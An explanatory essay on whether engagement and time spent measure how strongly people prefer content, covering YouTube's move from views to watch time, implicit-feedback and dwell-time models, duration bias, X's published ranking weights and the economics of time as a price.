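# Engagement and Time Spent as Measures of How Strongly People Prefer Content

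## What recommender systems record and what they infer from it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items an online service shows each user, such as videos on a YouTube home page, posts in an Instagram feed, or films on the front screen of Netflix. Amazon launched the first large and widely known one in the late 1990s, and social media companies made such systems central to their products during the 2010s. The systems record what each person clicked, skipped, shared and watched, and use these records to estimate what that person will do with items they have not yet seen. Companies have also treated the records as a measure of how much people value what they consume. If someone spends an hour on one video and a minute on another, they infer that the first matters more to that person. Economists have long made the same kind of inference. They call a preference inferred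 from what a person does a revealed preference, as opposed to a stated preference, which is what the person says they prefer.

### From a pool of items to a ranked list

The largest platforms hold hundreds of millions of items, too many to score individually each time someone opens the app. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a two-stage system, and most large platforms now use something similar. A fast, rough model first cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then predicts how this user would behave if shown each candidate, and the service sorts the candidates by that prediction, with some adjustments so that one creator or topic does not fill the whole list.

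The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that the systems essentially predict how a user will engage with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. Two users are similar mainly if they have engaged with the same posts, and two posts are similar mainly if the same users have engaged with them, so nobody has to label a video as funny or a viewer as a football fan. The predictions are not very good for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5 per cent. The systems are better at finding what will hold a large audience or a particular niche in the aggregate.

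Platforms differ in which behaviour they predict. Facebook has combined the probabilities of likes, reactions, reshares and comments into a weighted score. YouTube has ranked videos by expected watch time, counting a video that the user sees but does not watch as zero minutes.

### Why platforms rely on behaviour

Engagement is any recorded interaction with content, such as a click, like, reply, share or minute spent. A click records only that the person opened an item. Dwell time is how long they stay on it after opening it or scrolling to it, and watch time is how many minutes of a video they play. All of these can serve as implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that the system treats as a sign of interest. Explicit feedback is a deliberate report, such as a star rating, a survey answer or a press of the "not interested" button. The two can overlap, since a person who presses "like" to register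 approval is both engaging and reporting.

Recommender systems came to rely on behaviour more than ratings largely because there is so much more of it. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings from half a million customers for a public competition, or about 200 ratings each. In an example from the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos that average 20 seconds and skipping half of what comes up, leaves records on over half a million videos. Explicit controls are also easy to miss. In a survey of 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, reported in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), 44 per cent did not know that the "not interested" button existed.

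Engagement data has advantages besides its volume. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, add that behavioural signals avoid the ambiguity of rating scales (one person's three stars may be another's four) and reflect what users do rather than what they say. Engagement is also recorded within seconds, for every item. A company may care about revenue, or about whether people are still glad to use the service next year, but it has no good way to trace either back to the placement of one post on one evening. These are good reasons for an engineer to use engagement, but most of them concern how easy it is to collect, and a signal that is plentiful and prompt may still not measure what the engineer hopes it does.

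Even the simplest log entry depends on a definition. On 24 August 2026, YouTube (2026) began counting a "view" from the first frame, so a video that starts playing because someone's cursor rests on its thumbnail now adds a view. Total views can therefore rise even if viewers' behavior stays the same. YouTube now calls the older count, which requires a click or some seconds of play, the "engaged view". The change did not affect recommendations.

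### Four questions about one log entry

Suppose a viewer opens YouTube in bed at 11:20 p.m. to find out how to fix a dripping tap. They searched for washers that afternoon, and the home page shows a six-minute repair guide in third place out of ten. They tap it and watch it through. Autoplay then starts a compilation of boat accidents on slipways, which plays in full for twenty-two minutes. The viewer flicks past two clips in a few seconds, starts an hour-long lecture about Roman concrete, and puts the phone down twelve minutes in, at midnight. The session has lasted forty minutes. Tandon, in a *Businessworld* article from about 2015, puts the average YouTube session on mobile at more than that.

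An analyst who wants to learn about this person's preferences could ask four things of each entry in the log:

1. Did the person notice the item?
2. Did they prefer it to the alternatives?
3. How strongly did they prefer it?
4. Would they endorse that preference on reflection?

Watch time is evidence of a viewer's preferences only if the viewer was looking at the item, and the log doesn't reliably show that. If a viewer taps the third video in a list and never scrolls down to the tenth, the tenth has a watch time of zero, the same as if they had read its title and rejected it. People pay more attention to items near the top of a list, so a platform has to separate the effect of position from taste before it can learn anything from a click. The log can also overstate attention. If the viewer leaves to brush their teeth while a video is playing, the log still counts those minutes.

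A preference is always for one thing over another, so the evidence for it depends on what the alternative was. When the viewer flicks past two clips and stays with the lecture, that is decent evidence that they preferred the lecture to those clips. Watching the boat compilation is weaker evidence, because it started automatically and the viewer could keep watching by doing nothing. The viewer's main alternative was also sleep, which the ranking model doesn't consider because it only compares videos with other videos.

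Preference strength is how much a person prefers one thing to another, not which one they prefer. The log supports more than one answer here. By minutes watched, the boats come first (22), then the lecture (12), then the repair guide (6). By the share of each video played, the guide and the boats tie at 100 per cent and the lecture comes last at 20. Both rankings are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the viewer cared more for the lecture or the guide. Neither reflects what is arguably the most telling fact, that the viewer would have looked for another repair guide if this one had been missing, whereas any of a hundred compilations could have replaced the boats.

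That leaves reflective value, which is how much a person judges something worth having on considered thought, outside the moment of consumption. The next morning our viewer fixes the tap, means to finish the lecture, and wishes the boats had been twenty-two minutes of sleep. But imagine a second viewer with an identical log who had come home from a miserable shift and thinks of the boats as the best part of the day. The two logs match entry for entry. No formula that works on those entries alone, however clever, can give the two people different answers, and so the difference has to come from somewhere else: from asking them, from what they do on other days, or from an assumption. (Neuroscientists also separate the pull towards a reward from the pleasure of getting it, which suggests one way in which a person could keep watching something they do not much enjoy.)

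A recommender system can predict taps without measuring how much people value the content, because habit, position on the screen and tiredness all help to predict them. A model's success at predicting engagement therefore does not show that engagement measures value.

### YouTube's change from views to watch time

YouTube ran into these distinctions early, and its response became the standard example of a platform replacing one behavioural measure with another. In 2011 it launched a machine-learning system to maximise video views. Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director responsible for search and recommendations, told Tandon that views went up a lot and everyone was happy, until the team looked at whole sessions and found that some with more views seemed to be the worst experiences. In his example, a user who wants to see a boxing match taps a thumbnail that promises the fight, but the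 video is of someone talking about it. The user gives up within a minute and ends up clicking on four videos before reaching the footage. Each disappointing video counted as a view, so the system scored better when users had to click through more of them. YouTube made the same complaint about clicks and abandoned videos in its 2012 explanation, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*.

Viewers click on a video before they have seen it, so a click shows that its thumbnail and title beat the others on the page. YouTube's March 2012 announcement, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing. It said YouTube would now rank videos mainly by time watched, but would still give clicks some weight.

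Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) dates the switch to 15 March and reports that daily views fell about 20 per cent in one day. Goodrow's interview with Tandon gives the fall as almost 20 per cent. People who made misleading videos for a living called to say the site was broken. One had quit his job and did not know how he would pay his mortgage. By May, average watch time had risen to four minutes, from one minute the year before.

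YouTube had just set its system to raise watch time, so one would expect watch time to rise whether or not viewers were better off. The number of visitors is slightly better evidence of whether they were. According to Business Insider, just as many people came to the site as before, which at least suggests that the change did not drive them away.

The company's stated reason, as Goodrow told Tandon, was that "people's time is precious to them," so if they spend more of it on YouTube, then YouTube must be providing more value to them. The argument is strongest in an example YouTube gave later, in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights watches twenty minutes of them and only a few seconds of a video of somebody discussing the match. The fan has seen both, wants one particular thing, and leaves when it isn't there. What the fan notices, prefers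 and endorses is very probably the same here, and watch time is plainly a better measure than clicks.

YouTube went further than this, though. In its 2012 explanation, the company told creators that it was optimising for how a video contributed to a longer session, including the views that came after it. Misleading thumbnails are a good reason to check whether people watch the video they clicked on, but a much weaker reason to reward that video for what they watch next.

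Advertising is one reason for that, since a longer session has room for more advertisements. The Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a reprint of a 2019 Bloomberg investigation, reports that YouTube came to this conclusion in 2012 and set a company-wide goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in October 2016. YouTube's 2012 explanation openly listed more revenue for its partners among the benefits of more watching. Gamba and colleagues point out that the user-quality and revenue accounts are not mutually exclusive, which seems right. Goodrow could sincerely have believed that longer viewing meant happier viewers while the company also knew that it meant more advertisements.

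Goodrow wrote in *You know what's cool?* (2017) that the billion hours represented viewers' enjoyment. In February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer in a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction pressed him on the billion-hour goal, and he answered, "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" (The Star, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*, 2026). The jury nonetheless determined that the company had designed its platform to hook young users, and YouTube has appealed (Scripps News, *YouTube joins appeal for verdict that faulted them for social media addiction*, 2026).

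A company's motive for adopting watch time does not determine whether watch time is a good measure of value, but the motive probably does affect which mistakes the company fixes quickly. Misleading thumbnails annoyed viewers and also wasted minutes that could have carried advertising. A compilation that keeps someone up until midnight wastes no such minutes, and it counts as a success when measured by watch time. In the 2021 post, Goodrow conceded that "not all watchtime is equal", because he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. By then YouTube was also surveying viewers, and it counted only the time spent on videos they rated four or five stars out of five as "valued watchtime".

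## How clicks and minutes are turned into a measure of strength

A ranking model needs one number for each item, but a log holds clicks, seconds, repeat viewings and complaints. Engineers have to choose how to convert these into a single number, and every conversion depends on an assumption about how the amount of behaviour relates to the strength of preference. One of the most influential early methods is based on the assumption that more behaviour does not mean a stronger preference.

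### Repetition as confidence

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008) describes a system that Hu, Koren and Volinsky built to recommend television shows. They had no ratings, only a record of what each anonymised user had watched. For each user and show, they counted how many times the user had watched the show, including fractions, and called this number r. Watching 70 per cent of a show gives r = 0.7, and watching it twice gives r = 2.

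It would be natural to treat r like a star rating, with 2 better than 1. Hu and colleagues thought this was a mistake. A person's favourite thing on television may be a film they watch once, while they watch every week a series that they merely quite like. The count is still useful, because a single viewing has many possible explanations (the viewer may have been asleep, or may have stayed on the channel after the previous show), whereas it is hard to explain weekly viewing unless the person likes the series at least somewhat. They therefore split r into two quantities:

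p = 1 if r > 0, and p = 0 if r = 0

c = 1 + αr

Here p is the preference, either 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and c is the confidence in it. The constant α sets how fast confidence grows, and Hu and colleagues got good results with α = 40. A show the user has never watched has p = 0 and c = 1. A film watched once and a series watched ten times both have p = 1, but c is 41 for the film and 401 for the series.

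The model then gives each user a list of numbers, x, and each show a list of the same length, y. To predict a preference it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which is written x·y. Training looks for the lists that make this total as small as possible, summed over every pairing of a user with a show:

Σ c(p − x·y)² + λ(Σ‖x‖² + Σ‖y‖²)

The second part keeps the numbers small so that the model doesn't memorise the data. The first part multiplies each squared error by the confidence. If the model predicts 0.8 where p is 1, the weighted error is 1.64 for the film and 16.04 for the series. If it predicts 0.2 for a show the user has never watched, the weighted error is only 0.04, which is sensible because the user may never have heard of the show. Hu and colleagues could not drop the unwatched shows, because most of the evidence of dislike is somewhere among them.

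They also adjusted for an older form of autoplay, a television left on one channel. They counted each successive show for less, with the third counting for about half. Under this rule, the boat compilation that started by itself at bedtime would count for less than its twenty-two minutes.

The system separates preference from confidence more cleanly in its inputs than in its outputs. It recommends the shows with the highest x·y, a continuous number. Because errors on the series count about ten times as much as errors on the film, training tends to push the series' prediction closer to 1. The user then sees more shows that resemble the series, which is roughly what would have happened if the system had treated the count as strength of preference. Hu and colleagues also tried a version in which confidence grows with the logarithm of r, and it worked well too. So at least in their data, good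 recommendations did not depend on exactly how repetition was converted into confidence.

### The 30-second rule

Search engines have a similar problem with clicks, because people often click on a result that turns out to be useless. A popular remedy is to count a click as a sign of satisfaction only if the searcher stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. Fox and colleagues proposed this figure after collecting satisfaction ratings from searchers through a browser plug-in. Others then used 30 seconds as a fixed cut-off for re-ranking results and expanding queries.

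*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples in which the 30-second rule is wrong. One person searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" and spent 55 seconds on a page that was difficult to read. Another wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm and spent 19 seconds on a page that was easy to read. Human judges rated the first visit a failure and the second a success, the opposite of what the rule predicts. Someone can spend 55 seconds working out that a medical page doesn't answer their question, and people leave quickly once they find a good answer to a simple question.

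Two examples are too few to show how often the rule fails, and its successes are hard to interpret because the base rate of satisfied clicks is high. In a study by Kim and colleagues, judges rated the clicks from 7,500 searches on a commercial search engine and labelled 82.8 per cent of them satisfied. A rule that called every click a success would have been right more than four times in five without using dwell time. To account for this, Kim and colleagues tested their own method on a balanced set of 1,602 satisfied and 1,602 dissatisfied clicks.

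Kim and colleagues compare each click's dwell time with those of similar clicks instead of with a single threshold. Their method groups clicks by features such as topic and reading difficulty, and estimates two distributions of dwell time for each group, one for satisfied clicks and one for dissatisfied clicks. It then checks which distribution a new click's dwell time fits better. Thirty seconds can therefore suggest satisfaction on a recipe page but dissatisfaction on a page about surgery. Estimating so many distributions requires far more data than judges could label, so the researchers added 104,000 clicks that they labelled automatically, treating a click as dissatisfied if the searcher then reworded the query. The method's new features predicted the judges' ratings significantly better than earlier methods did.

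The judges, though, were estimating someone else's satisfaction from the query, the page and the searches before and after. They used a five-point scale, which Kim and colleagues reduced to satisfied or dissatisfied. The result is a better estimate of the chance that a visit succeeded. As with the television shows, extra seconds change that estimate but don't measure how much the searcher valued the visit.

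### Comparing a reader with other readers

On a news site a longer visit is more often a good thing, but the raw seconds are still hard to compare. People read differently on a phone and at a desk, and a slideshow takes a different amount of time from an article. Yi, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Clicks*, handled this at Yahoo by measuring each visit against others of its kind. They took the logarithm of the dwell time, t, and computed

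z = (log t − μ) / σ

where μ is the average log dwell time for that device and type of content, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread around the average. Suppose a typical article visit lasts 30 seconds on a phone and 60 seconds on a desktop computer, and σ is 0.7 for both. A visit of 60 seconds on the phone then has z = 0.99, about one standard deviation above average, while the same 60 seconds on the desktop has z = 0.

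When time spent is put on a log scale, going from 10 seconds to 20 counts for as much as going from 10 minutes to 20. This keeps a few people who wander off with a page open from dominating the averages. It also assumes that each doubling of time means the same increase in interest. An engineer may well use a log scale because it makes the data look tidier, without anyone having checked that assumption against readers' opinions.

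A z-score shows whether a visit was long for its type of content. If readers get more out of articles than slideshows, subtracting each type's average μ removes that difference, so an average article and an average slideshow both score zero. An engineer who normalises by content type can therefore use dwell time to compare one article with another, but not to compare articles with slideshows. The same problem comes up with video.

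### How YouTube gets minutes out of a click model

After YouTube switched from counting views to rewarding watch time, its engineers needed a model that predicted minutes watched. Covington and colleagues' 2016 paper on YouTube's recommender describes how they built one by slightly changing a standard method for predicting clicks.

The standard method, logistic regression, estimates the probability that a viewer will click on a video. Each impression (one showing of one video to one viewer) counts once in training, whether or not it led to a click. Covington and colleagues instead weighted each clicked impression by the time the viewer then spent watching, while still counting each impression without a click once. So a click followed by five minutes of viewing counts five times as much as a click followed by one minute.

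To see what this does, take N impressions that look identical to the model, of which k led to clicks, with watch times T₁, T₂ and so on, measured in minutes. Since the model cannot tell these impressions apart, it has to assign them all the same p. Training picks the p that maximises

ΣT · log p + (N − k) · log(1 − p)

where ΣT is the total number of minutes watched. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives ΣT / p = (N − k) / (1 − p), and rearranging that gives

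p / (1 − p) = ΣT / (N − k)

The left-hand side is the odds of a click under the weighted model. The right-hand side is the total watch time divided by the number of impressions that nobody clicked. YouTube wanted the expected watch time per impression, which is ΣT / N. This differs from the right-hand side only in the denominator, and the two denominators are nearly equal when clicks are rare.

For example, suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 viewers click and watch for 5 minutes each, or 100 minutes in total. The learned odds are 100/980 = 0.102, and the true average is 100/1,000 = 0.1 minutes per impression. In general, the odds equal the expected watch time divided by one minus the click rate, so a click rate of 2 per cent makes them about 2 per cent too high. When YouTube ranks videos for a viewer, it can use the odds directly as an estimate of minutes watched per impression.

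The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common. If 500 of the 1,000 impressions lead to a play of 12 seconds each, viewers again watch 100 minutes in total, but the odds are now 100/500 = 0.2, double the true figure. In a full-screen feed where every video starts playing by itself, there may be no unclicked impressions to divide by, in which case engineers have to predict watch time another way.

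Even where the mathematics works, expected watch time combines the chance that someone watches with how long they watch, and someone interested in preference strength would want to keep these separate. Over 1,000 impressions, the same average of 0.1 minutes could come from 20 viewers watching for 5 minutes, 100 watching for one minute, or 2 watching for 50 minutes. For one viewer, a 2 per cent chance of watching for 5 minutes scores about the same as a 0.2 per cent chance of watching for 50. It isn't obvious that these should be equal. A video that a few people would watch for an hour might matter more to its audience than one that many people sample and drop. Ranking by expected watch time means assuming that every minute is worth the same, regardless of who is watching or what they watch.

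Covington and colleagues wrote that YouTube kept tuning its final ranking objective with live experiments, and that the objective was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression. They preferred watch time to click rate because ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos, but they did not present expected watch time as a theory of value.

### Why long videos collect more minutes

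Suppose a viewer likes a comedian but loses interest in any video after about 40 seconds. The viewer will watch all of a 15-second or 30-second clip, but only 40 seconds of a one-minute or three-minute video. The viewer's interest is the same in all four cases, but ranking by watch time puts the longer videos first. Ranking by the share of each video watched has the opposite fault of favouring shorter videos, since the shares are 100, 100, 67 and 22 per cent.

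This is called duration bias, and it can grow with each round of training, because a system that ranks by watch time shows long videos more often and so collects more training data from them. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) worked on the problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*. They sorted videos into groups of similar length and replaced the seconds watched with a rank within each group. For example, watching 20 seconds of a 25-second clip might put a viewer ahead of 80 per cent of the people who saw clips of similar length, while 40 seconds of a three-minute video might put them ahead of only 45 per cent.

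Their model predicts this rank, then converts the prediction back into seconds using the watch times in that group. Because of the conversion, the three-minute video in this example would still score higher than the clip, with a predicted watch time of 40 seconds against 20. Zhan and colleagues wanted to predict watch time accurately, without distortion from the system's past favouritism. They were not trying to remove the advantage that long videos have over short ones, so a company that adopts their correction and then ranks by predicted seconds will still favour longer videos.

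*Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses the rank of a watch time itself as the sign of preference. It compares each watch time with what is usual for similar users and for similar videos. Finishing a video therefore counts for less when the viewer finishes nearly every video, which seems right, since it is then weaker evidence of preference.

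Short clips have a further problem that ranking within a group can't solve. If half the viewers of a 15-second clip watch all of it, they tie for first place, even though some would happily have watched for ten minutes and others were about to leave. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, tried to estimate how long each viewer would have kept watching if the video had been long enough. This is closer to a measure of how strongly each viewer prefers the video, but the log has no viewing data past the end of the clip, so the estimate depends on a model of why people stop watching.

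Foreground Digital (2026) reports in *X published the real rules of reach* that the ranking code X, formerly Twitter, published in August 2026 gives no video-viewing credit to clips shorter than ten seconds. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December the code also contained a score for finishing a video longer than 30 seconds, but that X had set that score's weight to zero.

Comparing each video only with others of similar length would change the ranking of the videos from the late-night session. Twelve minutes of an hour-long lecture about Roman concrete may well be more than most people watch, while playing a boat compilation to the end may be quite ordinary. The lecture, which came last by share played, could then come first. But this correction also hides any real preference people have for hour-long lectures over short compilations, or the reverse. Watch time alone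 doesn't show how much of the gap between long and short videos comes from preference and how much from the effect of length on the measure.

### Adding likes, replies and complaints together

The methods so far each begin with one kind of behaviour. Large platforms now predict many kinds at once. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* lists, among its predictions, how long a person will watch a video and how likely they are to hide or report it, and Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* includes how long they will spend looking at a post. To turn such a list into a ranking, a platform can multiply each prediction by a weight and add up the results:

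score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(report) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this viewer will take that action if the platform shows them the post. The platform chooses the weights, which set how much each kind of behaviour counts relative to the others.

In March 2023, Twitter published much of its recommendation code, which gave outsiders a detailed look at one set of weights. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, calculated that a like was worth half a retweet and that a reply which the post's author then answered was worth 75 retweets. The weights on negative actions ranged from −74 to −369, according to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter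 Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it let people improve their feeds by taking a little time to mark what they did not want. It also noted that Twitter had already changed the published file once since releasing it.

X has since rebuilt the system. The code it released in May 2026 "reads like one transformer model and a handful of pipes", according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. The transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, predicts what people will do, but engineers still set by hand how much each action counts. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale had assumed these hand-set weights were gone, then found a weighted sum of 22 actions in the May code.

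The May release left out the values of the weights. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like") that X added them on 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch interview in which Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said people would be "fairly shocked" by what the company was releasing. Several Slashdot readers pointed out that nobody outside X can check whether it runs the published settings.

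X has kept changing the weights. The table compares the August weights with those reported in early December by Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code.

| Predicted action | August 2026 (Foreground Digital) | December 2026 (Mick) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Reply to an original post by someone with whom the viewer has a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 5 |
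| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

A weight on its own shows very little about how much an action matters to the ranking. In August, an ordinary reply had a weight of 5 and each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004. Viewing time can still add more to a post's score than a like does, although some readers of the code concluded that X gives time little importance. If the model predicts that a viewer has a 4 per cent chance of liking a post, the like contributes 0.02 to the score. A 0.5 per cent chance of replying contributes 0.025, a 0.05 per cent chance of copying the link contributes 0.01, and a 0.1 per cent chance of pressing "not interested" contributes −0.043. Ten predicted seconds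 of viewing contribute 0.04, twice as much as the like and four times as much as the copied link. These probabilities are invented, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the way the model scales its predictions also affects what each term contributes.

The same article corrects a claim that spread soon after the August release, that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The formula uses the model's estimates of how likely this particular viewer is to like or report the post, not counts of likes and reports, and a report is much less likely than a like.

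### What a weight means and who chooses it

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* and Foreground Digital both report that, according to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect how often people perform each action as well as the action's value. X gives rare actions larger weights so that their tiny probabilities still affect the score. The score therefore can't be read as an expected value, and the ratio between two weights doesn't give X's view of the actions' relative worth.

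The published weights are hard to interpret because they combine how much an action says about preference with how rare the action is. In an expected-value calculation, rare actions count for less because their probabilities are low, and there is no reason to offset that unless one thinks they are more informative or more important. When X weights copying a link at 40 times a like, part of the difference reflects a belief that people copy links to posts they value more, and part reflects how few people copy links. X publishes only the combined number. The penalties have the same problem. Blocking someone is usually a stronger rejection than muting them, yet a block has a weight of −31.2 and a mute −58.8, so the weights can't simply rank actions by how strongly people feel. Blocks may have the smaller penalty because they are more common.

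X also adjusts each post's total score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a multiplier of 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and a reduction for each further post by the same author, so that the second keeps 62.5 per cent of its score. Engineers have good reasons for wanting variety, but these rules can put a post in third place even when the viewer isn't expected to like it less than the post in second.

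The platform's own staff set the weights, and outsiders can see little of their evidence. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the August release documents one change from start to finish, a 15-point bonus that raises a mutual follow's reply weight from 5 to 20. Mick lists five values for the "not interested" weight: −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes are increases of exactly 10 per cent, and the last is an increase of 5 per cent. These changes look more like someone at X adjusting the weight and watching the results than like a measurement of how much users dislike seeing a post they don't want.

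Changing one weight also changes the effect of the others, because only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. Between August and December, X raised the penalty for "not interested" by 29 per cent and the weight of a like by about 42 per cent, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79. The value of copying a link fell from 40 likes to 28, although X didn't change its weight.

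Companies can learn from the results of a change. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Merrill and Oremus reported in 2021 that after evidence linked the angry reaction to misinformation and toxic posts, Facebook cut its weight to four, then to one and a half, and finally to zero. The original weight makes sense if one assumes that a stronger reaction means a post matters more to the person reacting. That may have been true, since people care about what makes them angry, but it did not follow that they wanted to see more of it.

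X seems to have run into a similar problem with replies. It now labels posts that fish for replies, and according to its code, "predicted replies are not counted" when X ranks a post with that label. Mick could not confirm that X has turned this setting on, but thinks it probably has. Some platforms have tried to base their weights on better evidence by fitting them to survey answers. Otherwise, the company's staff estimate what a typical reply means and set the weight accordingly, and that weight applies equally to thanks and insults.

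## The argument that time spent shows how much people care

Most of these formulas are based on the assumption that people spend more time on the things they care about more. Goodrow treated this as common sense when he explained YouTube's switch to watch time. Economists had worked out a more careful version of the argument decades earlier, and that version is quite good.

### Time as a price

Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, complained that economists treated the cost of a night at the theatre as the price of the ticket, even though everyone agrees that seeing a play also takes time. He argued that the full cost is the ticket price plus the opportunity cost of the time, meaning the value of the best other use of it. If a playgoer with a $30 ticket could have spent the evening on something worth $40 to them, the full cost of seeing the play is $70.

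Most online content costs no extra money to view, because the site is free or the viewer has already paid for a subscription. *Time Use and Household-Centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy* (2021), citing the economists Goolsbee and Klenow, notes that what matters to the consumer is then the value of the time they give up.

This makes time look like a better signal than most of the others a platform collects. Pressing "like" or telling a survey that one loves documentaries takes almost no time or effort, but watching a two-hour documentary takes two hours that the viewer can't replace.

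The argument also implies a minimum value for what people watch. Suppose someone spends t minutes on a video, and each minute would be worth w to them in its best other use. If they chose freely and knew roughly what they were getting, the video must have been worth at least w × t to them, because otherwise they would have done the other thing. For example, someone whose time is worth 10 cents a minute and who watches for an hour must have expected at least $6 of value.

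Goolsbee and Klenow used this kind of reasoning in 2006 to estimate the value of the internet from the hours people spent on it. Multiplying hours by wages gives only the value of the time people gave up, and people usually get more from a thing than they give up for it. So they also estimated how much less time people spend online when their time is worth more. If people whose time is worth more spend only slightly less of it online, the internet is probably worth far more to them than the time they give up. Recommender systems normally have data on hours but not on the value of each user's time, so they can't make the same correction.

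### Five premises

Inferring strength of preference from minutes requires roughly five premises:

1. The person chose to spend the time.
2. The time had another use.
3. A minute costs the same whatever the item and whoever spends it.
4. What people choose in the moment is what they value on reflection.
5. Their behaviour does not depend on the system that measures it.

Economic reasoning and some arithmetic are enough to find where the first three premises fail, but premises 4 and 5 need separate evidence. A viewer might freely choose the boat compilation, knowingly give up sleep for it, and regret it in the morning. Another might linger on a post only because they know the feed will then show them more like it.

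### Whether the person chose to spend the time

Minutes logged while nobody is watching are probably concentrated in long videos, in whatever autoplay starts next, and in content that people use to fall asleep. A platform that treats these minutes as time spent watching will overestimate how much people care about this content. If the minutes were spread evenly across all content, they would do little harm, because the time logged for every item would rise by about the same proportion.

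Autoplay is harder to assess when the viewer is awake and looking at the screen. They could stop the video at any time, so one might say that they choose to continue at every moment. But stopping takes some effort, if only the effort of noticing that there is a decision to make. Call that effort e, measured in the same units as value. If the viewer keeps watching, it shows only that

value of the video + e ≥ w × t

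Autoplay makes little difference when the viewer has a thumb on the screen, because e is close to zero. But if the viewer is half asleep with the phone propped against a pillow, e may be the largest term in the inequality, and the viewer could watch twenty-two minutes of boat videos that are worth almost nothing to them. Hu and colleagues made a rough allowance for this by giving each successive television show on the same channel less weight.

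The first minute of a video is weak evidence of how much the viewer cares, because it mostly reflects the title and thumbnail. Later minutes are usually better evidence, because by then the viewer has seen some of the video and chosen to keep watching. But they are also weak evidence when the thing the viewer came for doesn't appear until the end. For example, someone might sit through nine dull minutes only because they want to find out which restaurant won.

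People probably watch less when their time is more valuable, such as on the night before an early shift, but this would be weak evidence that they choose deliberately how much to watch. Becker pointed out that even impulsive and habitual households tend to respond to changes in costs, because costs limit what anybody can do. Similarly, a viewer who has to get up for work may watch less without ever weighing one use of the evening against another.

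### Whether the time had another use

A person gives something up by spending time on content only if they could have done something else with that time. A passenger on a stalled train with no book and nobody to talk to gives up very little by watching videos for an hour. For that passenger, w is close to zero, and so is the minimum value that the hour implies for the videos, even if the passenger loves them.

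Doing two things at once causes a similar problem. Suppose someone listens to a two-hour podcast while painting a fence. They would have painted the fence anyway, so the podcast took up almost no extra time, but it is logged as 120 minutes. Becker knew that one period of time could serve several purposes, and assumed for simplicity that its cost could be divided among them in one correct way. That is reasonable in a general theory of households, but a platform that wants to compare podcasts with films would have to divide the cost without knowing what else the listener was doing.

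w also changes over the day and week. Becker's model allows an hour's value to differ between weekdays and weekends, and between day and night. The same viewer might give up ten minutes of paid work to watch one video and ten minutes of staring out of a bus window to watch another. Timestamps could help separate these cases, but the platform would still have to guess what the viewer would otherwise have been doing.

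### By how much an item beats the alternative

Watch time can rank two items in the wrong order even if the viewer chose freely, could have used the time for something else, and gave up equal value with every minute.

Suppose a viewer's time is worth 10 cents a minute. A guitar lesson is worth 50 cents a minute to them for ten minutes, after which they have learned what they wanted and turn it off. A set of car-crash clips is worth 12 cents a minute to them for thirty minutes, and then they get bored.

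| | Guitar lesson | Car-crash clips |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 10 | 30 |
| Total value | $5.00 | $3.60 |
| Value of the time given up | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Net gain | $4.00 | $0.60 |

The viewer spends three times as many minutes on the clips as on the lesson, but gains more than six times as much from the lesson. Both choices are rational, because each minute of the clips is worth 2 cents more to the viewer than the next-best use of that minute, and each minute of the lesson is worth 40 cents more.

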